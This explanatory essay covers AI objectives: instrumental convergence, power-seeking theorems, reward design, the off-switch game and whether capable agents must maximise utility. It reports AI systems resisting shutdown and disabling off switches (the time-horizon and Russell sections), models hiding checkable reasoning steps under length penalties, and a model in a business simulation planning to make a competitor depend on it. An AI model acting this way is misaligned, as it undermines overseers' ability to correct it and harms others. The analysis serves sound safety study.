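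Sometimes the law can't be identified from the data. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity, which pulls with strength 1/r² at distance r, with a spring-like force of strength r. The two are equal at r = 1, so a planet moving at the right speed follows the same circle under both, and even a perfect recording of any length can't distinguish them. If the planet instead starts from rest at r = 2, gravity pulls with strength 1/4 and the spring with strength 2. After 0.4 units of time, the planet's distance from the center differs by 0.138 between the two laws. With a typical measurement error of 0.1, one reading would point to the wrong law about a quarter of the time, and the average of nine readings would do so about 2% of the time.

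This can't fully explain the result of Vafa and colleagues, because their orbits varied, and a spring-like force would put the sun at the centre of each ellipse instead of to one side. But it shows why an agent that acts may learn things a predictor can't. The agent can choose an experiment that distinguishes the two laws, if the information is worth the resources it takes to get.

### When to stop thinking

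Working out a law or a plan takes effort, and an objective determines how much effort is worthwhile. Suppose the cleaning robot has a task worth 1, and each step of thought halves its chance of failure. After k steps it succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−k). If each step costs c, the expected result is

1 − 2^(−k) − ck

The first step of thinking adds 0.5 to the chance of success, the second 0.25, the third 0.125, the fourth 0.0625 and the fifth 0.031. If success is worth 1 and each step carries a penalty of 0.05, the robot should stop after four steps, because the fifth adds less than the penalty. With no penalty, it should never stop, because each step still adds a little. If success is worth 100 and the penalty is still 0.05, the robot should take ten steps, so making success a hundred times more valuable justifies only six more steps.

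Computation can reduce an agent's reward in several ways. A robot whose reward is profit has to pay for the electricity its computer uses. A cleaning robot that runs its computer and wheels on one battery has less energy left for cleaning after a long calculation. Designers can also charge for computation directly, as Baum and Durdanovic did with a tiny tax in their Hayek system.

Discounting gives the robot a reason to stop thinking even when thinking uses no energy. If each step delays the result by one unit of time, the expected result after k steps is γ^k × (1 − 2^(−k)). With γ = 0.95, the robot should again stop after four steps. With γ = 0.99 it should stop after six, and with γ = 1 it never has a reason to stop.

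Other work waiting to be done has the same effect. Suppose the robot has twelve steps in total and plenty of similar tasks. If it spends four steps on each, it attempts three tasks and completes 2.8 on average. If it spends one step on each, it attempts twelve and completes six. Careless work is the better policy here, provided that a failed task costs nothing. (Chollet's efficiency is a different matter, since it concerns how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill.)

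### Penalties for long answers

Designers can apply the same idea to a reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The reward could be 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0001 for each token (a word or part of a word). A correct answer would then earn 0.9 if it took 1,000 tokens and 0.8 if it took 2,000. In principle, the model should write another 1,000 tokens only when they raise its chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

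The training method can upset this balance if it scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem and divides by the spread of their rewards. If all the attempts are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels the size of the penalty. A penalty of 0.000001 per token then pushes the model towards short answers as hard as one of 0.0001. If all the attempts are wrong, the shortest still scores best, so the model learns to give up quickly on hard problems.

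Designers can prevent the first effect by leaving out the division, so that a small penalty has a small effect, and the second by penalizing length only in correct answers. Even then, the objective penalizes only the text a model writes. The model might learn to leave out steps that people need to check its work, even if it still does the same reasoning internally.

### Networks trained to save energy

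If saving energy were the only objective, the easiest solution would be to do nothing, as it was for the robot that only avoided pain. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, ruled this out by giving a network input that it could not ignore. It saw images of handwritten digits in counting order, starting from a random digit and returning to 0 after 9. Each of its 784 units received the brightness of one pixel, plus signals from the other units. The training objective was to minimise

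the average of |pixel + signal from other units|

over all units and moments. This approximates the energy that a brain spends on firing neurons and on passing signals between them.

The network could not change the pixels, so it had to cancel them. It learned to predict the next digit and send negative signals to the units that digit would activate. Neuroscientists call this predictive coding. The predictions became more precise as the sequence went on and the network had more evidence about its position. An average of about 17 units made most of these predictions. When the researchers disabled them, the network predicted only a blur that resembled the median of all the digits.

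The result is less surprising because, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge, the quantity inside the bars is the prediction error if the signal is minus a prediction. The result also depended on which energy use was penalised. When they penalised only the units' final output, the network kept its units quiet with strong, imprecise negative signals and used more energy overall. *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* (Zhang, Chitic and Bohté, 2025) studied the same idea in networks whose units send brief pulses, as real neurons do.

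*Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* (Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann, 2025) tested a harder version with photographs. The network received seven small patches of a photograph in turn, as an eye does when it moves around a scene. It was also given the direction and distance of each eye movement, but not where each patch was in the photograph. Training for low energy use still produced an internal record of these positions, which explained more than 90% of the variation in the true coordinates.

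The network needed this record to predict the next patch. When the researchers disabled the 22 of its 4,096 units most closely tied to position, its signals resembled the current patch instead of the next one. Disabling 22 random units made no notable difference. Networks that learned to name the objects in the photographs didn't develop this record. Penalizing energy use can therefore produce a small world model where an objective that sounds more ambitious doesn't, provided that the input is predictable and the network can't block it.

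### Why different goals call for the same means

A machine can use fewer resources, or it can acquire more. Computer scientist Steve Omohundro and philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that advanced machines will tend to acquire more, whatever their final goals are, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, money and computing power. A machine is also less likely to reach its goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one. So a machine that is good at choosing how to reach its goal will seek resources, protect itself and its goal, and improve its own abilities, unless doing so would hinder the goal more than help it. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", although the machine would work them out for itself instead of having them built in.

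The argument assumes that the machine has a goal, can plan, and can gain resources that are worth the effort. The machine doesn't have to be hostile or enjoy power.

Alex Turner and several colleagues formalized part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Suppose a robot stands between two doors. The left door leads to room A, where it must stay. The right door leads to a hall, where it must choose room B or room C and stay there. Each room gives a different reward per step, and the robot gives future rewards so much weight that only its final room matters. Three rewards can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways. Two of these put the highest reward in A, so the right door is better in the other four.

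In the proof, whenever the left door is better, swapping the rewards of A and B makes the right door better, so at least half of all possible distributions must favour the right door. The share grows with more rooms on the right, reaching 90% with nine. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the guaranteed share in one small example from a half to three-quarters. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

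The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally, that rewards depend on the state it is in, and that its surroundings have enough symmetry to allow the swaps. It also counts every distribution of rewards equally, but designers choose rewards for a purpose. For example, they may put the reward in room A because they want the robot to wait there. Even a goal that nobody intended depends on how the system was trained. The CoinRun agent learned to go to the end of the level because the coin had always been there during training.

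"Power" in the theorem means access to many possible outcomes, which is often harmless. A robot that goes into the hall gains options without taking anything from anyone. The result becomes worrying when the options depend on something people also need, such as land or control of the off switch.

### Replies from philosophers

*Instrumental divergence* (J. Dmitri Gallow, 2024) also starts from randomly chosen desires and uses decision theory to work out which choices those desires would favour. Gallow finds biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards keeping one's present desires.

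The first can be quite weak. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a gamble with an even chance of C or D, and each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1. The gamble's value is the average of two random numbers, so it is less likely to be close to 1. It is the best choice 29% of the time, compared with about 35% for each of the certain outcomes. A bias this small can help describe agents on average but would be a poor basis for predicting what a particular machine will do.

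Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent can change its goal without being irrational about means. If the cleaning robot gives up cleaning and takes up chess, it no longer has the goal of a clean floor, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has.

This is right about the robot after the change, but a robot that plans ahead decides before the change whether to resist it. If it predicts today that a new goal will make it neglect the floor tomorrow, preventing the change is a way to keep the floor clean. It has a reason to do so if its goal is a clean floor, but not if its goal is to follow whatever instructions it has at the time. Designers can influence which of these goals the robot has, at least as far as training lets them choose a goal at all.

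*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic question of what it means for resources to promote a goal. If a robot's job already has a 99.9999% chance of success, a second battery might raise that chance by less than a millionth. The battery would promote the goal in that sense, but this doesn't show that the robot will go to any trouble to get it. The paper considers accounts of promotion based on probability and on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither supports the version of the argument in which resource-seeking is dangerous.

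The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that an AI could want some power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. They compare it to states, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, partly because they may care a little about people elsewhere. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because states also hold back when rivals can retaliate, and a much more capable AI might have less reason to fear retaliation.

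### Bounded, short-term and unbounded objectives

How strongly a machine seeks resources depends on how much it would gain from having more. The calculation for thinking also applies to resources. Suppose each extra unit of resources halves the robot's chance of failing at one job.

| Objective | Cost per unit | Units worth gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Finish one job, worth 1 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Finish one job, worth 1 | 0 | No limit |
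| Reach at least a 95% chance of finishing | Any | 5 |
| Earn 1 for every unit | 0.05 | No limit |

The second row shows that a machine with a bounded goal can still keep seeking resources. The robot can never score more than 1, but if acquiring resources doesn't lower its score, having more always makes success slightly more certain. It might add a spare battery, then a second robot, then cameras to check that the floor is clean. A downside to acquiring resources stops this only if the robot's objective counts it. If the robot takes batteries from other people and the objective leaves out their loss, taking them doesn't lower its score.

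In the third row, everything above 95% counts as equally good, which avoids the problem. The robot is then indifferent to gathering a sixth unit, so designers who want it to stop at five would have to add a small penalty for gathering more.

The time horizon also matters. Suppose the robot's work is worth 1 each night, and each evening there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off for good. Disabling the switch would be worth 0.01 to a robot that counts only tonight's work, 0.04 to one with γ = 0.5, and about 50 to one with γ = 0.99. A penalty of 0.05 for disabling the switch would deter the first two robots but not the third.

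Patience has a similar effect on saving. If the robot's money grows by 10% per step and its reward is whatever it spends on cleaning, waiting one more step increases its discounted reward whenever 1.1 × γ is above 1. It should spend the money at once if γ = 0.9, but if γ = 0.95 it always gains by waiting, so it would save forever and never clean. With a fixed end date, it would still save until the last moment before spending.

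Short horizons and modest goals therefore give a machine less reason to gain control, but they also limit what it can do. A robot whose objective covers only tonight won't repair a pipe that will burst next week. It also has less reason to learn how its surroundings work, since long tasks are the ones that require an accurate world model.

Language models have shown some of this behaviour in the simulated business tests. In Andon Labs' Arena, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies, though nobody had told it to control its competitors. The plan may have been a sub-goal of earning money, or the model may have been imitating the many accounts of ruthless business people in its training text. A better test would give the same model a target of exactly $1,000 in some runs and no upper limit in others, and vary the length of the simulation. If control is a means to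 money, the model should seek less control once it has reached the target.

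## Whether a general intelligence needs one fixed objective

Machines built to clean floors, earn money or keep their batteries charged can all benefit from understanding the world and gathering resources. A designer could therefore perhaps pick almost any objective and get much the same intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) takes this idea to its limit, hypothesising that maximising one reward could account for every ability associated with intelligence, provided the agent lives in a rich enough environment.

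### One reward in a rich world

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is for being less hungry. The squirrel needs perception to recognise good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to choose where to bury them and memory to find them again. It also needs some social intelligence to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. It isn't rewarded for these abilities directly, but it would go hungry without them.

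Designers could produce any one ability by rewarding it directly, as when a robot gets a reward for naming objects. Silver and colleagues make the stronger claim that abilities appear even when nobody rewards them directly. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry stone, invent machines and set up a company. The choice of reward would then matter little for how capable the agent becomes.

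Silver and colleagues also think a single reward helps the abilities work together. Researchers on the board game Go used to study openings, tactics and endgames separately and found them hard to combine. AlphaZero received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned to balance all of them. Legg and Hutter measured intelligence by averaging an agent's success over many environments, but Silver and colleagues argue that one environment is enough if it is as varied as the natural world, because a long life in it contains many different tasks.

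The best possible pebble collector would almost certainly have many abilities, since it would use any ability that helped. A learner starting from nothing is much less certain to become that collector, because walking along the beach brings in a few pebbles immediately, while founding a company brings in none for years. Silver and colleagues conjecture that such a learner would succeed, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience it would need.

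A critic in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complains that the paper asserts it repeatedly without specific evidence. The second complaint is a little harsh, because AlphaZero is evidence, though its world is far simpler than a squirrel's. But the hypothesis is hard to test. If a pebble collector never learned to talk, defenders of the hypothesis could always reply that its beach didn't require talking. Course slides from McGill University describe the paper as a thought experiment, which seems about right.

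### The designer's contribution

Silver and colleagues also describe a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and therefore learns to handle utensils, predict messes from conversation and encourage children to be tidier. Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase whose paper *Reward Is Not Enough* shares its title with Byrnes's essay, replies that the robot could also keep the kitchen clean by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a designer has to add constraints and check them again whenever the family gets a parakeet or has a baby. The robot can't safely learn by trial and error that it must not kill anyone. Glukhov concludes that much of the intelligence comes from the designer rather than the reward.

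The murderous robot is consistent with the hypothesis, because getting rid of a family also takes perception, planning and social intelligence. The example shows that a simple reward can produce ability without restraint. Glukhov's point about human knowledge is stronger when applied to how the robot learns what "clean" means. Silver and colleagues suggest that a person could inspect the kitchen occasionally and score it. That person already knows that a spotless glass counts as clean and a hidden pile of dirty plates doesn't, so the robot learns from scores that depend on a lot of human judgment.

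Designers also choose the robot's sensors, its learning method and the order in which it meets problems. Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge has to come before learning, and give the example of a newborn gazelle that must run from a lion at once. So a system with a simple reward can still be complex, and nobody has measured how much of a learner's success comes from each part.

### Several rewards instead of one

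In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that one reward can produce knowledge, learning and imitation. They object to a scalar reward, a single number at each step. They would give the agent a vector reward, a list with a separate number for each thing that matters.

Designers usually turn several aims into one number by weighting them and adding them up. Suppose an office cares about cleanliness and quiet.

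| Plan for the day | Cleanliness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum all day | 10 | 0 |
| Stay at the charger | 0 | 10 |
| Sweep by hand | 4 | 4 |

If cleanliness has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, vacuuming scores 10w, staying at the charger scores 10(1 − w) and sweeping always scores 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two plans scores at least 5, so no choice of weights will make the robot sweep, even if everybody in the office would prefer that.

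The designer could instead score each day by the lower of its two totals, so that sweeping gets 4 and the other plans get 0. This score is still a single number, but the designer can't calculate it by adding up a fixed reward for each minute, because the value of a quiet minute depends on how much the robot cleans during the rest of the day. The example therefore counts against weighted sums, but not against every way of reducing two aims to one number.

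Strict priorities are harder to express. Suppose no amount of cleaning can justify any increase in the chance of injuring someone. If the reward for a clean floor is 1 and the penalty for an injury is 1,001, the robot will accept a one in 10,000 chance of an injury to clean one floor, because the expected penalty is only about 0.1. Any finite penalty fails this way when the chance of injury is small enough. With a vector reward, the robot can compare the chances of injury first and consider cleaning only to break ties. Probably no one wants this, though, because every movement carries some tiny risk and the robot would never move.

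Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards help an agent adapt. If the robot receives a single reward of +2, it can't tell whether it earned 2 for litter or 3 for litter minus 1 for noise. If it receives the two numbers separately, it can learn about both, and the robot can then change its behaviour almost immediately when the office later decides that noise matters twice as much. This is a practical advantage even where a single number could represent the goal.

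Their argument from biology is less convincing. Like Heylighen, they point out that pain and hunger work over different timescales, and they conclude that the two can't share one reward signal. But Keramati and Gutkin's drive combined several bodily needs, and discounting can give an urgent need priority. Animals evolved separate systems for pain and hunger, but that doesn't show that combining them is impossible.

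### A task that no simple reward can express

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of reward cannot express some tasks.

Suppose the cleaning robot visits two rooms, one after the other, and can mop or sweep each of them. The office wants it to mop exactly one room, either one, so that people always have a dry floor to walk on. The designer has four rewards to set, m₁ and s₁ for mopping and sweeping the first room, and m₂ and s₂ for the second. Mopping only the first room must beat mopping both:

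m₁ + s₂ > m₁ + m₂, so s₂ > m₂

Mopping only the second room must beat sweeping both:

s₁ + m₂ > s₁ + s₂, so m₂ > s₂

Both can't be true, so no choice of the four numbers works. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general reason. If two policies are both optimal under a Markov reward, so is any policy that takes some of its actions from one and some from the other. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If the mixture is optimal, playing rock every time is too. (Unpredictability does pay against an opponent who remembers earlier rounds, but the opponent's memory is then part of the situation.)

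Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues picked random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and more of them had none when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The researchers also developed an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but the designer must know exactly how the environment works to use it.

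The mopping task and the rule that forgives only the first broken vase both break the condition about time that Bowling and colleagues identified. The mopping task becomes easy if the robot remembers the first room. Bowling and colleagues also show that if the reward may depend on the entire history, the four standard conditions of utility theory are enough to guarantee that a suitable reward exists. The designer can reward each step by how much it increases the worth of the history so far. The mopping task therefore requires memory but not a second reward. However, an agent that lives for years has a history far too long to use in this way.

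Other goals violate the standard conditions. Suppose the robot should clean as much as possible while causing no more than 10 complaints a month on average. A careful plan cleans 5 floors a day and causes 10 complaints a month. A loud plan cleans 8 floors and causes 14 complaints, so the robot should choose the careful one. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot works that month or stays at its charger. The careful plan then averages 2.5 floors and 5 complaints, and the loud plan averages 4 and 7. Both are within the limit, so the robot should choose the loud plan. No single reward can produce this reversal, because replacing both plans with the same third plan half the time doesn't change which one has the higher average reward.

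The rule is simple to write down with separate rewards for cleaning and complaints. The mopping task can also be solved this way, without memory. One reward gives +1 for each mopped room, the other gives −1, and the robot must score at least 1 on the first and at least −1 on the second. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that several rewards can pick out every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra freedom requires giving up at least one of their conditions.

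These results matter to a designer who wants a particular behaviour. They are only weak evidence against the hypothesis that reward is enough for intelligence, since a robot that mops both rooms by mistake could still be very intelligent.

### Whether predicting text is a goal

Language models seem to show that broad ability doesn't require a reward. In an interview with Sutton, Patel proposed that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton answered "That's not a goal", because predicting tokens doesn't change the world or influence which tokens arrive. Patel agreed that it isn't a goal about the external world.

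Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "goal". Next-token prediction has an objective function, since training lowers a loss, but Sutton wants a goal to be something an agent can bring about. During pre-training, the model can only predict text that people have already written. If it wrote the text itself and were rewarded for finding it predictable, it could earn the reward by repeating one word forever. The ordinary loss doesn't reward this, because the model's predictions don't change the training text.

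Sutton also objected that language models have no standard for what is right to say. A model learns what a person said in some situation, not what would have happened if the person had said something else. Patel replied that pre-training could give a model sensible first attempts, which it could then improve through experience. Sutton doubted this, arguing that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get stuck with it. Patel also mentioned models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that models can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, but said they have to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience.

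Silver and colleagues had also written that prediction provides no principle for choosing actions, and they expected systems that imitate people to stay close to what people already do. Similarly, a large collection of videos of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine.

The history of language models supports both sides to some extent. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when given a few examples in its prompt. So an objective that doesn't specify particular tasks can produce broad ability. But the model learned from text written by people pursuing goals of their own.

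Developers then trained the models further on rewards. Long Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, described an early version in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People compared the model's answers, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions served as the reward. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The smaller model is unlikely to have known more. Training on rewards had mostly changed how it used what it knew, which fits Sutton's view that a system needs some standard for choosing actions, but not the view that reward has to produce the knowledge as well.

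### Pressures instead of final goals

If training consists of prediction followed by several kinds of reward, the resulting system may not have a final goal. An older proposal is to think of such systems as having pressures, which make some kinds of behaviour more likely without aiming at any outcome. A model might have pressures towards plausible text, politeness and passing tests, with the balance changing from prompt to prompt.

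The mathematics of a common training method makes this fairly precise. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's behaviour moves away from what it learned in pre-training. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose that when a model doesn't know an answer, it admits this 10% of the time and bluffs the other 90%. The designers reward an admission with 1 and a bluff with 0. The lower β is, the more this reward changes the model's original behavior. The model should admit ignorance 23% of the time when β = 1, 45% when β = 0.5, and 99.96% when β = 0.1.

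Even at 99.96%, the formula describes only how often the model gives each answer. A system whose final goal is honesty would also correct a misleading chart, while one under pressure to write "I don't know" might not. Pressures can also combine into something that behaves like a goal in long tasks, where the system must keep choosing steps toward the same result. The proposal is therefore a reasonable default for a model that answers single questions, but it needs testing on a model that works on its own for days.

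### Searching for novelty

A search can also do without a target. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), where they evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. An ordinary evolutionary search lets the networks reproduce whose robots finish closest to the exit. Novelty search ignores the exit and rewards robots for finishing where few others have. The score of a robot x is

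novelty(x) = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

where the neighbours include robots in the current population and an archive of earlier ones. If k is 3 and the nearest finishing points are 1, 2 and 3 units away, the novelty is 2. If they are 8, 9 and 10 units away, it is 9. The most novel networks produce mutated copies, and the process repeats. As more robots finish in one corner, that corner becomes less rewarding.

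In a moderately difficult maze, both methods found the exit, but distance-based search needed about three times as many attempts. In a harder maze with a dead end close to the exit, distance-based search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. Robots that entered the dead end were near the exit in a straight line, so distance-based search kept breeding from them. Once enough robots had reached the dead end, which happened soon, novelty search favoured those that went elsewhere. Clune worried that rewarding intelligence could mislead a search in the same way.

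The result depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley opened an outer wall, robots could earn high novelty scores by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search nearly always failed, as the ordinary search did. The researchers had also chosen to compare robots by where they finished. If they had compared the colours of the robots' lights instead, the search would have favoured new colours. So novelty search removes the target, but a designer must still decide which differences matter. Strictly, novelty is also an objective function, though one that changes as the archive grows.

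Recent open-ended systems, which aim to keep producing new and useful things indefinitely, often combine novelty with a fixed score. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues, including Clune, let a coding agent rewrite its own program. They kept an archive of earlier versions so that a mediocre version could still become the ancestor of a good one. Versions were more likely to become parents if they scored well on coding tests and had few descendants. The agent's score on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The archive helped, but the researchers could not have told which versions were better without the tests.

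Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), which evolves programs for problems in mathematics and computing, also needs an automatic evaluator. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model writes programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other. Each new program has to beat its predecessors, so the opponents get harder without anyone designing new tests. But the criterion for winning stays the same, so even this system has a fixed standard.

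### Agents that choose their own goals

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent could choose its own goals. His agent works on two levels. On the upper level, it picks a goal g, such as reaching a particular place. On the lower level, it pursues g and gets a reward of 1 for being there. Gershman calls the rule for picking g a subjective function because it depends on what the agent currently expects of itself.

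His proposal is that the agent should seek pleasant surprises. At each step, the prediction error δ is the reward plus the discounted value the agent now predicts, minus the value it predicted before. The expected prediction error of a goal is the average of

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

Each prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the first prediction and the actual rewards:

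expected prediction error = V − V̂

Here V is the value the agent will really get from pursuing the goal, and V̂ is the value it predicted at the start. The agent has to keep its predictions fixed, or nearly so, while it makes this comparison. These are some goals for a cleaning robot, with values between 0 and 1:

| Goal | Real value V | Predicted value V̂ | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
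| Return to the charger | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Reach the top shelf | 0.7 | 0.2 | +0.5 |
| Fly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean behind the fridge | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

The robot picks the top shelf. Once it has learned to get there reliably, its prediction matches the real value, so the error is 0 and the robot no longer has a reason to pick that shelf. A robot that maximised ordinary value would keep going back to the charger forever. The first robot couldn't keep its error high by making every goal maximally rewarding, because it would soon learn to predict the maximum and the error would fall to 0 again.

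Gershman also considers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂), in which a mastered goal keeps some of its appeal. With α = 0.3, the charger scores 0.3 and the top shelf 0.56. Once the robot has mastered the shelf, the shelf's score drops to 0.21, below the charger's.

To know that the top shelf in the table is worth +0.5, the robot must predict that it will do better than its current forecast. It therefore needs a separate forecast of its own improvement, perhaps based on how quickly it learned similar things. Gershman recognises that the upper level has to anticipate surprises, but he hasn't turned the theory into a practical algorithm. Nobody has yet shown which settings make the theory work, whether it can handle a vast number of possible goals, or whether it predicts which goals people choose.

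He cites evidence that rewards alone don't easily explain how people choose goals. In experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, most four- and five-year-olds who were told to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, but those invited to play a game to get a pencil tended to jump for a high one. The children playing the game chose a harder goal and then pursued it sensibly. They may have wanted to find out how well they could jump, or they may simply have liked jumping.

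*Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests a different upper level. The agent collects pieces of knowledge, such as short programs for playing melodies, and tries to keep a collection that it can modify in many different and predictable ways. In Minecraft, for example, it would learn general building techniques instead of perfecting one fortress. The score is a form of empowerment, applied to the agent's knowledge instead of its surroundings.

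Both proposals let everyday goals change while the rule for choosing them stays the same. Gershman notes that one can always rewrite his two levels as a single ordinary learning problem by counting the agent's predictions as part of the situation. So the agent's designers have still given it a fixed objective, even though it has no fixed goal in the usual sense.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

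In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences but start out uncertain about what they are. It would use human behaviour as evidence to revise its estimate of those preferences, while its aim stayed fixed.

The main attraction of uncertainty is that it gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a cleaning robot finds papers on the floor. Throwing them away is worth 1 if they are rubbish and −3 if somebody needs them. The robot can throw them away immediately, or propose doing so and let a person stop it. The person makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

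| Robot's belief that the papers are rubbish | Throw them away | Let the person decide |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.89 |

At 80% the robot should let the person decide. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed this kind of choice in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), where the person can switch the robot off.

The main objection concerns the second row. Above about 96%, the robot trusts its own judgment more than the person's, so it should ignore an order to stop. That is sensible if its confidence is justified. But the robot interprets human behaviour with a model, which somebody has to supply, of how people act on their preferences. If the model assumes that people always object when they mind, the robot will take every silence as permission, and more evidence will only make it more confident. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*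 (2018) that a robot with mistaken assumptions of this sort can refuse to shut down.

Russell's proposal therefore works best while the machine is very uncertain. Designers could keep its confidence below the threshold by making it always assume that its model may be wrong in ways it hasn't considered, but then it would keep asking about every piece of paper.

### Whether capable agents must maximise one number

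The claim that a general intelligence needs no fixed objective can mean that nothing scored it during training, that it has no final goal after training, or that no single number describes its choices. People often argue for one of these claims and conclude another.

A language model's training has an objective, but the trained model may have no final goal. A hand-coded chess program had no training, yet it searches for winning moves. A robot could have clean floors and quiet offices as final goals but no way to compare them, so no single number would describe its choices. A number can also describe the behaviour of something that has no goals, such as a stone on the floor, which behaves as if it were maximising the time it spends there.

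According to a well-known argument, capable agents must nevertheless act as if they maximised one number, called utility, averaged over the possible outcomes. Suppose a robot prefers a mop to a broom, a broom to a vacuum cleaner and a vacuum cleaner to a mop. A dealer can keep charging it a cent to swap the tool it has for the one it prefers, until it has no money left. The argument is that a capable agent will protect itself from all such schemes, which it can do only if its preferences satisfy the standard conditions.

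The philosopher Adam Bales concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that this argument fails, but he thinks the way it fails teaches us something about how to model advanced AI. One weakness is that an agent only needs to resist the schemes it encounters. For example, a robot that never trades with dealers loses nothing by having circular preferences about mops.

The robot's preferences could also have gaps without being circular. Suppose it prefers a good mop to a cracked one but can't compare either with a vacuum cleaner. It might swap the good mop for the vacuum cleaner and then the vacuum cleaner for the cracked mop, and end up with a worse mop than it started with. It can avoid this without ranking mops against vacuum cleaners if it never accepts something worse than an option it has already given up. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has defended a rule of this kind.

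Giving the highest score to whatever sequence of swaps this robot makes would describe it with a single number, but wouldn't help predict what it will do next, because the same method works for the stone. A utility description is useful only if the number depends on a few things, such as clean floors or money, and continues to fit in new situations. This can only be checked by looking at the particular system, not established by an argument about exploitation.

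Gaps in preferences might even be useful. Thornley suggests training agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer working life, so that they wouldn't give anything up to stop someone from switching them off. The cleaning robot would still prefer more clean floors to fewer when the length of its day is fixed. Designers would have to show that training can produce this lack of preference, and that it lasts once the robot learns how many more floors it could clean tomorrow.
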